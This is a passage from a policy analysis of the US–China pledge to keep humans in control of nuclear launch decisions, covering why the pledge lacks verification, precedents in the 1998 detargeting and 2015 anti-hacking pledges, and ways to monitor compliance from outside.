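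Tianjiao Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, has called for the United States and China to share a definition of human control. The practical case for one is strong, because without it each government can choose a standard it already meets. Even a loose definition would be useful. If both sides agreed only that a human must act after the warning of an attack, they would settle whether an automatic retaliation system is allowed.

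One reason to keep the rule simple is that governments are more likely to accept it. China declined the longer formula in Seoul but affirmed the shorter one in Lima. Simplicity may also make the rule easier to keep. The American economist and strategist Thomas Schelling argued that rivals who barely communicate can hold to a line that differs in kind, such as no nuclear use at all, much more easily than to a limit that is a matter of degree. "No machine may launch" is a line of the first kind. If the rule instead required "enough time to refuse," governments could dispute whether eight minutes is enough.

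Under a strict definition, arrangements that don't involve AI could also count as failures of human control. A president who must decide within eight minutes on an unfamiliar briefing arguably fails the refusal standard already, and would have failed it in 1983. The United States would be reluctant to sign a text that classifies its own launch-on-warning option as a loss of human control, and China may soon have the same objection if it is moving towards a similar posture. Supporters of a stricter rule could reply that the definition should expose this risk. They would probably be right, but they would then be negotiating about launch on warning, which is a much harder subject.

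The simple rule has a serious weakness: it permits the most likely changes, such as a leader approving a machine's assessment with no other source to check it against. It could also do harm if officials treated the presence of a human as proof that the system was safe and stopped asking what information that human had.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for some of the stricter standards than for others. To prove that two sources of warning are independent, a government would have to reveal how data move through its warning system, which would help an attacker deceive both sources at once. The refusal standard requires less disclosure, because a government could describe how it trains officers to question an alarm, and how often they reject planted errors in exercises, without revealing what its sensors can detect. The other side could not easily confirm the figures, but it would have a specific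 claim to ask about.

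## Why the pledge has no verification provisions

Neither government has published a reason for leaving verification out of the Lima statement. Sullivan came closest when he said the two sides had to start somewhere. According to the White House transcript, when a reporter asked how Beijing had arrived at its position, he said he couldn't speak to Chinese decision-making and the reporter would have to ask Beijing. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

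The public record shows the state of nuclear talks in 2024 and, more generally, each side's views on inspections. Any other reasons for the lack of verification provisions have to be inferred from the history of arms control and from how software works. These inferred reasons are probably more important, because they would have hindered verification even if relations had been good.

### Diplomatic reasons

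A readout is the wrong kind of document for verification rules. New START needed a protocol of more than 150 pages to set out who could inspect what, how often and with how much notice. Such rules are also slow to negotiate. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, came after two rounds of talks that began in 1980. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) found that the negotiators were still arguing over inspections in the final stages, after they had settled the limits. Even the single sentence agreed in Lima took about a year, by Sullivan's account.

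Still, Biden and Xi could have promised to negotiate the rules later, but they did not. Nor did Trump and Xi when they agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan points out that these also lack an enforcement or verification mechanism, although Bessent had described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency". Lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Biden had two months left in office when he went to Lima, an obvious reason not to start a long negotiation, but Trump had more than two years left when he made the September agreement.

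The specialists who might have drafted such rules were not meeting. American and Chinese officials had held arms control talks on 6 November 2023, and the United States wanted a second round. On 17 July 2024, four months before the Lima meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China would "hold off" on further talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the packages that the United States had approved since the first round, including two sets of military electronics worth a total of $375 million, $300 million of parts for F-16 fighters, and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. The ministry said that the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that the United States was fully responsible, according to *China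 halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (DW, 2024). The State Department replied that linking the two subjects made an arms race more likely.

This is the best-documented reason, but it explains less than it seems to. Sullivan travelled to Beijing that August, and Xi affirmed the Lima sentence in November despite the sales. Beijing was evidently willing to discuss nuclear weapons through political channels while refusing technical talks. Wilfred Wan of SIPRI writes in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) that there is "little indication" that states can separate nuclear issues from their wider rivalries, and he gives the July suspension as an example. Lima was a small exception, perhaps because agreeing on the sentence didn't require specialists.

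Chinese officials have also objected to inspections for decades, arguing that transparency hurts the weaker nuclear power. A country with a few hundred warheads depends partly on its rival not knowing how many it has or where they are, while a country with several thousand could still retaliate after a surprise attack even if its rival had counted them. Chinese officials therefore prefer transparency about intentions, such as the promise of no first use, and they want the United States and Russia to cut their much larger arsenals first. The Lima statement suits that preference because it declares an intention without revealing anything about forces.

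The objection is weaker now that China has more than 600 warheads, but it is not just an excuse, and other countries have made it too. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty, which opposed inspections in 1932 because some of Britain's stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". The shortage was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about it. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi, in a progress report for the Carnegie Endowment, note that China, Russia and the United States all express support for arms control but disagree profoundly about its purposes and preconditions. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that both sides have to be open to a deal in principle before anyone can design a way to enforce it, and that they do not seem to be today.

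### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare, despite the expense of arms races, suggests that the two governments would have struggled to agree on inspections even if both had wanted them. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. A country could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but they would learn other things too. A deal therefore needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that it exposes the inspected side to attack.

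Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model with two countries. Country B might arm in secret, and country A watches it. A rewards B for holding back and withdraws the reward if it catches B cheating. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, B will comply if

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves, which A can offer to B. G is what B gains if it succeeds, and k is what the attempt costs. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

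If p = 0.1, S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.4, in arbitrary units, the temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 10 − 0.4 = 0.6, and A must be able to detect at least 22 per cent of attempts. If A can do that with spies and satellites, the deal needs no inspections. The superpowers limited their long-range missiles on this basis in the 1970s, once they could see the silos by satellite. If A can detect only 5 per cent of attempts from outside, B has to let inspectors in.

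What state A learns from inspecting state B may also help it attack B. Beyond some level of openness, A would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, so B will refuse to open up that far. A deal is therefore possible only if the openness needed to reassure A is no more than B can safely allow.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors had to examine both the office and the palaces to be sure that the work had stopped, but what they learned could help someone kill him. His fear was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown.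 Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

### What an inspector of command systems would learn

Coe and Vaynman write about weapons, but the trade-off is probably worse for command systems. Under New START, a Russian inspector could count the warheads on an American missile without learning how to prevent its launch. An inspector confirming human control would have to learn how a launch happens, which is much of what an enemy needs to know to prevent one.

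| What the inspector needs to know | What it helps to prove | How an enemy could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Which people must act before a launch, and where they are | No machine can launch by itself | Kill them or cut them off first |
| How crews authenticate an order | Software cannot issue a valid order | Forge an order or block a real one |
| How sensor data reach the officers who assess a warning | Officers have an independent source | Deceive or jam every source at once |
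| How long each step takes | The leader has time to refuse | Time an attack to land before the decision |
| What happens if contact with the capital is lost | There is no automatic retaliation | Judge whether killing the leaders would prevent retaliation |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to solve. Technical methods that hide unrelated secrets might help with some of the others, but here the proof of compliance would itself be the damaging secret. If inspectors confirmed that China had no automatic retaliation system, Washington would also learn that a strike on China's leadership might delay or prevent a response.

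Chinese secrecy is only part of the reason the pledge has no verification provisions. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, but US policymakers then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal because of what Soviet inspectors would see. The two governments might also disagree about what to inspect. Su and colleagues report that in China, nuclear command, control and communications refers mainly to software and applications in technical systems. The much wider American definition covers the infrastructure for awareness of threats, planning, decision-making and directing forces.

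### Technologies in the "dead zone"

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies on two properties to find out which make the trade-off most severe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. It matters because an inspector who examines a widely used technology will probably learn about much else.

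Long-range missiles have been easy to distinguish from space rockets since about 1970, and they have few uses, so the superpowers were able to limit them. Plants that make nuclear fuel are hard to tell from plants that make bomb material, but they are isolated, and many states have accepted intrusive inspections of them. Arms control is hardest for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and that are widely integrated. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and place cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites in it. The only arms control agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but has no inspection system. The Lima statement is similar in that it makes a commitment without providing for inspections.

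Anti-satellite weapons show how hard it is to verify limits on technology with both peaceful and military uses. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to limit these weapons in three sets of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the overlap between peaceful and military uses made it "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could disclose too much about American space systems.

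Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies both theories to AI, agrees that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. The Lima statement is far narrower, because it concerns one decision that a few people make in a few places. But an inspector would have to make a finer distinction, between a military program that advises and one that decides, and these could be the same program in the same room with one setting changed.

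The theory does not fit nuclear command perfectly. Vaynman and Volpe left communications and other support technologies out of their data. Their measure, integration, could also make inspections of nuclear command look too promising. Command is fairly isolated from civilian life, so it might be grouped with the fuel plants, where inspections have worked. But integration measures how much an inspector might learn about other things, and the main danger with a command system is what the inspector learns about the system itself.

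For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. The Lima statement already does this, since it covers who decides to use nuclear weapons and does not limit any equipment. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that under this approach a country can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable when the violation is interference with a satellite, but a violation of the Lima statement could be a nuclear launch.

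### Why governments wait

Governments also have reasons to put off detailed rules while a technology is new. Perry World House (2026) lists the wish to keep flexibility among the obstacles to agreement, citing political scientist Justin Key Canfil's 2026 article "The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies". In an earlier working paper, *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil (2019) describes how secrecy causes the delay. A country that leads in a technology keeps it secret so that others cannot copy it, but secrecy also makes it hard for the leader to tell how fast its rivals are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Early limits appeal only to a country that has reason to think its lead will be short.

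Washington and Beijing probably each know little about how far the other has automated its warning software. Neither could be sure that a detailed limit would constrain its rival more than itself, so both had a reason to keep the wording general. This is a guess about motives, and Canfil's argument does not explain why they made a pledge at all. They may have found an unverified pledge attractive because it ruled out only a use of automation that neither wanted and restricted nothing else.

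Perry World House thinks people often overstate this obstacle, because the speed that matters for reducing risk is how fast armed forces can adopt AI, and they adopt it much more slowly than companies release new models. If that is right, the two governments have more time to write useful rules than the pace of AI research suggests.

### The trouble with inspecting software

Even a government willing to open its command posts would find it hard to prove anything about the software inside. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts nuclear facilities, where inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, with data centres, where permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical trace that would tell them apart. A warning centre presents the same problem, since a program that waits for an officer's approval can run on the same hardware as one that doesn't.

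Software is also easy to change. A new missile silo takes months to build, and satellites can see the work, but switching a program from recommending an action to taking it might require changing only one line of code, which technicians could do after inspectors left. The two sides could not simply ban changes between inspections, because every military has to fix faults and close security holes.

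Software is also hard to verify because it can be copied. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching its destruction, but watching technicians delete a program would confirm only that one copy was gone. The host could also show inspectors a different version from the one on the live system.

Some researchers are more hopeful about verifying AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Baker, who argues that the problem could become about as manageable as nuclear verification has been if governments concentrate on physical inputs such as chips and prepare the methods in advance. Counting chips makes sense for a huge AI system that needs thousands of them, but a program that classifies radar signals might run on one ordinary computer. Baker's broader advice to look for something physical is more useful here, because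 launch controls include keys, safes and switches. If a launch circuit has no power until two people turn their keys, an inspector has less need to trust the software connected to it.

### Does the pledge need checking at all?

Perhaps the two governments left out verification because they saw no need for it. Countries want to check their rivals' missile numbers because secretly building extra missiles gives a country an advantage. But a leader who secretly hands the launch decision to a machine gives up the office's greatest power, and if the machine makes a mistake, the enemy will retaliate against the leader's own country. The incentive to keep control may be even stronger in China. The Communist Party has insisted since Mao's time that it must control the military, and a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself would be outside that control.

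The same point follows from Coe and Vaynman's inequality. If the gain from cheating in the example above were 4 instead of 10, the right side would be 0.1 × 4 − 0.4 = 0, and B would comply even if A could detect nothing. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases because a country that would not arm anyway needs no deal. Having little to gain from cheating is probably a large part of why neither side insisted on verification in Lima, and it also implies that the pledge changed very little.

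The argument is weaker once a leader considers dying in the first strike, because a leader who wants to keep the decision may also want to be sure of retaliation after a successful attack on the capital. Su and colleagues warn that a country may automate more if it doubts it could still strike back, and that AI-enabled conventional weapons add to the problem because they can target command networks. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared losing the ability to retaliate. A leader could instead authorise generals in advance, as President Eisenhower did in the 1950s, which would keep the decision with humans. But a leader who doubts the generals' loyalty might prefer a machine, and Xi replaced the commander of China's Rocket Force, which operates its land-based missiles, during a purge in 2023.

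The Soviet Union did not announce its retaliation system, Perimeter, which had been in service for years before the Western public learned of it. This is a counterexample to one possible defense of the self-interest argument, that nobody would need inspectors because a retaliation system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so its owner would announce it.

A leader who wants to make the decision may also lack the time. In the earlier example of a missile with a 12-minute flight, the leader had no time at all. A leader who is unwilling to absorb the attack and respond later has to save time elsewhere, and automation is one way to do that. Su and colleagues describe how the fear of missing a real attack by fast or stealthy weapons could lead governments to automate more widely and more quickly. Chinese technical writers have shown this fear, but China's leaders may not share it.

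The most serious objection is that a state could erode human control without meaning to cheat. A warning centre might begin by using software to filter out false signals. Later the software also ranks the remaining signals, then it recommends a response, and eventually the recommendation is the first thing on the leader's screen. The officers who knew how to work without it retire. Each change saves time and leaves a human to approve the result, so nobody regards it as a breach. The leader's wish to keep the decision doesn't prevent this, because nobody proposes to take it away. Perry World House makes the related argument that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations than on what any one model can do.

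The self-interest argument also leaves out the rival's uncertainty. Xi may be certain that he would never delegate a launch to a machine, but American planners can't be, and they tend to prepare for something worse. His restraint reassures them only if they can see it or already believe in it.

Leaders' self-interest protects the human-act standard fairly well, because few would install a machine that could launch without them, except perhaps to retaliate after their deaths. It protects the refusal standard much less. Leaders want to be able to refuse, but launch on warning may leave them no time, and they have less reason to want junior officers to feel free to reject an alarm. Self-interest barely protects the independence standard. Leaders want accurate warnings, but they lose no visible power when engineers merge two sources into one display, and they may never learn of the change.

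## How two earlier unverified US–China pledges fared

Before Lima, American and Chinese presidents had made security pledges to each other without agreeing on how to check them. In June 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to target strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The targeting pledge is the closer parallel to Lima because it also concerns settings inside a nuclear command system. There is much more evidence about whether the hacking pledge was kept, because companies could often tell that someone had broken into their networks.

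### The 1994 model for detargeting

The Clinton–Jiang pledge copied one that Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had made in Moscow in January 1994. According to the text in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1994), they promised to order the "detargeting" of their long-range nuclear missiles by 30 May that year.

A long-range missile system stores several possible targets in its computers, and until then its everyday setting had been one of the wartime targets. A statement by the White House (1994) said that three of the four types of US strategic missile would hold no target information from day to day. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that needed a constant reference point, so crews would set it to an area of ocean. The statement reports only that Moscow "has told the United States" that Russia's measures were comparable.

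Bruce Blair, the expert who had publicised Perimeter, described the Russian side to a congressional subcommittee three years later. Blair (1997) said in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* that the Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. The General Staff could restore those targets in about ten seconds with one order over a computer network, and American crews could re-aim their missiles just as fast. A Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, whereas an American one would fall into the sea. Blair relied on his own research and acknowledged that nobody knew for sure what Russia had done.

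Neither government could check the other, because satellites can't see a missile's target setting and an inspector who read it off a screen would know only what it was at that moment. At the same hearing, Weldon (1997), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon*, quoted a 1996 letter in which the US defence secretary, William Perry, admitted that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting".

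To make an accidental launch less likely, Clinton and Yeltsin chose the measure that took the least work, but nobody could check it. Other measures would have been easier to observe. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) proposed removing the warheads from some missiles, which would take weeks to reverse. Satellites could watch the work, and inspectors could confirm the result under an existing treaty. Pinning open the switches that ignite the rocket engines would have taken less work, and maintenance crews would then have to enter each silo before anyone could launch from it.

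Clinton made much of it anyway. By June 1997 Curt Weldon, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, had counted 130 occasions on which the president had told audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at America's children, or something similar. Weldon wanted the president to certify to Congress whether the United States could verify this. In the debate, printed in the House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), the Democrat Ronald Dellums objected to the amendment's wording but agreed that "we are talking about trying to verify some things we cannot verify". Weldon supported missile defence and had a political reason to complain, but he was right that the president was stating as fact something the Pentagon could not confirm.

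### What Clinton and Jiang agreed

The United States had tried to get the same pledge from China before Jiang's visit to Washington in October 1997. The attempt failed because China wanted to pair the pledge with a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, according to *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998). Russia had accepted both in a 1994 joint statement with China. American officials would not, partly because Japan and other allies relied on US nuclear protection.

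By the Beijing summit of 27 June 1998, China had dropped the condition. Jiang announced at a press conference that the two countries "will not target the strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other" (transcript in Public Papers of the Presidents, *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing*, 1998). He then separately repeated China's own promise of no first use. When a reporter asked what the United States had conceded, Clinton replied that its position on first use had not changed.

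The sentence gave no more detail than the one in Lima. A reporter asked Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, whether "under their respective control" referred to weapons on NATO bases in Europe. Berger said it meant all missiles under US control and that he would rather not be more specific. Asked again, he offered to talk about it later, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998). The word "strategic" also excluded China's shorter-range missiles, some of which could reach American bases in Asia.

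At the same summit, China did agree to a procedure for inspection visits to confirm that American high-technology exports were where the buyers had said they would be. Two weeks earlier, by Erlanger's account, Chinese officials were still objecting that compulsory visits would violate their sovereignty. The United States could withhold the exports if China refused, but it had no similar leverage over missile settings.

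Clinton said the undertaking would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, show mutual trust, and send a helpful signal after the nuclear tests that India and Pakistan had just carried out. He was wrong about accidents, because a missile's target affects only where it lands, not whether it launches by mistake. Even that benefit disappears if the missile reverts to a wartime target, as Blair said Russia's did. Diamond reported in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that critics called such agreements unverifiable and largely symbolic. The claim about trust is harder to dismiss, since China had given up a condition it cared about to make the gesture.

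The detargeting pledge probably had almost no practical effect. The United States changed nothing, because its missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, as the Pentagon's spokesman noted in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998). He expected the two sides to work out any details "as necessary". China does not appear to have published any account of what it changed. Its long-range missiles of that period used liquid fuel, and by most outside accounts their warheads were stored separately, so crews would have needed hours to prepare a launch whatever target was programmed into the guidance computer.

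The undertaking formally still stands. In a joint statement on 3 January 2022, the leaders of China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France reaffirmed that "none of our nuclear weapons are targeted at each other". The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review that October still listed aiming missiles at the open ocean as American practice. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Chinese missiles are in fact untargeted. Less than two months after the joint statement, Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on a higher alert. If Moscow restored its wartime targets that week, the other signatories would have had no reliable way to know.

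### The 2015 pledge on trade secrets

The Obama–Xi pledge was worded more carefully. Under the text quoted by Conventus Law (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, with the intent of giving its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge still allowed spying for military or political purposes.

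It also set up a channel for complaints, which the Lima statement lacks. Officials were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious hacking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. This was not verification, since a government could only ask about hacking it had already found. Obama was wary, saying beside Xi that the question now was "Are words followed by action?" (Los Angeles Times, 2015).

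The best-known attempt at an answer came nine months later in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its clients. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, using data from its investigations, monitoring service and security products from early 2013 to May 2016. It counted a compromise whenever a group got into a victim's network from outside. It found 262 compromises, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

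The number of active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 per cent in two years and reported that security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its word. FireEye was more cautious because the decline had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. The pledge therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have helped it continue.

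FireEye's monthly figures seem to count a long intrusion again in each month it lasted, since April 2014 alone would otherwise account for more than a quarter of the 262 compromises. If so, companies could have lowered the figures by removing intruders sooner. The figures for the last few months are almost certainly too low, because victims often take months to discover a break-in and FireEye published in June 2016. Late discovery doesn't explain the drop in late 2014, however, because investigators had well over a year to find those cases before publication. The data also depend on who FireEye's customers were.

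### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye attributed the decline to both changes in China and pressure from abroad. Xi was bringing the military's hackers under tighter central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged officers from using state equipment for private jobs. These changes fit a decline that began before the pledge. But the largest reorganisation came only on 31 December 2015, when the military put its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, so it cannot explain the first year and a half of the decline.

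American pressure fits the timing better. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking, its first such charges against foreign officials, and the decline began within weeks or months. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against hackers, and by September news outlets were reporting that his administration was preparing to use them on Chinese companies. If this explanation is right, the pledge formalised a change that the United States had already begun to force. But the timing is only suggestive, because private investigators were also exposing the hacking and Xi was carrying out his reforms in the same months.

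The groups may also have become harder to catch, as Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) suggested when it reported the figures. FireEye saw one group replace its tools, partly with ones designed to avoid detection, after a public report exposed them. Another stopped attacking American organisations and turned to victims in Taiwan, India and Japan, though it still broke into US servers to use as staging posts. But FireEye found no coordinated change of methods across the groups. Better concealment probably accounts for some of the fall, but how much is unknown.

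Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. In one case that ran until March 2016, intruders collected and packed up files on navigational software at an American technology firm, probably to take them away. Navigational software is useful to navies as well as manufacturers, so this apparent breach may not have had a commercial purpose. To prove a breach, the United States would have to show that a theft had taken place, that the Chinese government had carried it out or knowingly supported it, and that the purpose was commercial. A victim can often establish the theft, but the sponsor and the purpose are much harder to prove. FireEye acknowledged that it could not determine the purpose without seeing what happened to the data afterwards.

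### Renewed theft

American officials later concluded that the theft had resumed or never stopped. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three men from a security company in Guangzhou with hacking several firms. One of the firms, Trimble, an American maker of positioning technology, lost data between December 2015 and March 2016, during the apparent lull. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that state-backed hacking of American companies was continuing, but this finding was not neutral, because it helped to justify new tariffs.

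The accusations became more direct in November 2018, when Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men with a hacking campaign that it tied to China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, and officials said the campaign violated the 2015 commitment. Beijing denied it. The charges are unproven, and neither man has stood trial, but prosecutors named a sponsor, a method and groups of victims, which is far more detail than anyone has been able to offer about missile targets.

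The volume of hacking therefore most likely did fall, then partly recovered, with civilian intelligence and its contractors doing a larger share of it. The pledge didn't prevent that recovery, but it gave the United States a standard to cite when it complained.

### How Lima compares

The entries for Lima assume a government that secretly lets software make the launch decision.

| | Detargeting, 1998 | Trade secrets, 2015 | Lima, 2024 |
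|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see a breach | The missile force itself | Victims and the investigators they hire | The people who run the command system |
| How soon | Possibly never | Often months, sometimes years | Possibly not until a launch |
| How quickly a government can stop complying | Seconds to minutes | Days to months, depending on existing access | Seconds if the software is in place, years if not |
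| What a cheat gains | A few seconds | Valuable technology, again and again | Faster or more certain retaliation |

The 2015 pledge was partly checkable because breaking it meant entering someone else's network, where the victim could keep the traces and show them to others. A government that restores a missile's target or removes the officer from a launch sequence changes only its own machines, so other countries get no such evidence. American officials could complain about stolen files at the twice-yearly talks, but under the Lima statement they would have little more than suspicion on which to base a complaint.

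A breach of the Lima statement might be easier to detect than a breach of the detargeting pledge. Building an automatic launch system from nothing would involve contractors, tests and training over several years, and some of that could leak or show up in intelligence. This advantage disappears if a government already has software that recommends a launch and only has to let it act. Returning to compliance could also take longer than the breach, because officers who have stopped assessing warnings themselves need time to relearn how.

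The pledge against commercial hacking was more tempting to break than the detargeting pledge, and breaches were easier for outsiders to detect. On Blair's figures, restoring a target in advance saves only ten seconds, so Russia and China had almost no reason to do it secretly, and we can learn very little from the lack of any reported breach since 1998. Stolen designs can be worth a great deal of money, and Chinese hackers kept taking them even though the victims could catch them. The gain from breaking the Lima statement is probably small for most leaders, for the reasons of self-interest already discussed, but larger for one who fears dying in a first strike.

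Two cases are too few to show how often unverified pledges work, and these two differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of verification. They do show that a pledge about hidden settings can last for decades without any evidence of whether either side keeps it. If Washington and Beijing reaffirm the Lima sentence every few years, as they have reaffirmed detargeting, that will be evidence of their diplomacy but not of what their launch software does.

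## Checks that need no access to command systems

A government that wants more than repeated pledges can look for evidence without access to the other side's command posts. It can observe from outside, such as by satellite, without permission. Published rules, expert exchanges and official talks require progressively more cooperation, but they can reveal things that satellites cannot detect.

### Watching from outside

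States monitor each other with their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which arms control specialists call national technical means. Analysts without access to classified information use open sources such as military doctrine, budgets and engineering journals.

| Evidence | What it could show about human control | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Who may order a launch | Officials write it partly for foreign readers |
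| Budgets and procurement notices | Purchases of warning software or automatic launch equipment | Totals hide small projects and omit secret ones |
| Technical journals | Which tasks engineers are trying to automate | Much research never enters service |
| Exercises | Whether crews wait for an order, and how long | Crews may know the script in advance |
| Satellite images | Warheads stored apart from missiles, which people would have to install | Software changes are invisible |
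| Spies and intercepted messages | Real procedures, including what happens if the capital goes silent | A source may lie or know only part of the system |

Monitoring exercises may be the most useful of these checks if an intelligence service can intercept the messages. The service could then measure the time between a simulated warning and the launch order. If the order repeatedly came within seconds, it would be hard to believe that a person had decided to give it. A gap of ten minutes is less informative, because the leader might have spent it thinking or might have approved the recommendation on the screen without considering it.

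Missile tests reveal much less. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026, its third such test since the 1980s, according to Perry World House. Foreign radars could measure how far it flew. But a test crew normally has its date and orders well in advance, so the launch shows little about who would order a real attack.

Spies could provide the best evidence, but a government can't easily use it. If the United States accused China of automating its launch decision, it would have to either explain how it knew, which could let China find the source and cut it off, or ask other countries to take its word.

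AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a typical inference from open sources, concluding that nobody is about to let AI decide on nuclear war. It gives three reasons: China's "Chairman Responsibility System" gives only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, the authority to launch nuclear weapons; authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand over important decisions; and armed forces are spending their large AI budgets on work other than nuclear decision-making.

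The conclusion is probably right, but mainly because leaders want to keep their power. The rule about the chairman is weaker evidence than it seems, because other accounts leave open whether Xi needs the commission's agreement, and a rule about who may give an order doesn't exclude an automatic retaliation system that Xi switched on in advance.

The claim about spending is the weakest part. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) cites an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. That estimate covers every country and doesn't separate nuclear command from other uses. A $20 million project to automate part of a launch system would be about 0.2 per cent of the 2023 total, and changing a program that already recommends launches might cost almost nothing. The claim also fits badly with US Strategic Command's 2025 testimony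 that it would use AI to speed up human decision-making.

Finding no sign of a project is some evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger if outsiders would probably have noticed one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a country is building an automatic launch system. If such a project required new bunkers and flight tests, outsiders might detect it 80 per cent of the time, and finding nothing would lower the analyst's estimate to about 1 per cent. If the project consisted only of software, they might detect it 20 per cent of the time, and finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 4 per cent. These figures are illustrative and ignore false leads.

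Even if outsiders reached a firm conclusion about launch authority, they would not have examined most of the command system, including the uses of AI that, as RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes, fall outside the Lima statement. They could, for example, correctly conclude that only Xi can order a launch and still know nothing about the software used to warn him of an attack.

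### Published rules, reports and audits

A government can fill some of these gaps by publishing its own rules. The United States, China and Russia have all made statements in 2026, though none is specific enough to check.

Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The memorandum may also have replaced Biden's stricter framework of October 2024, so anyone relying on that framework would need to check.

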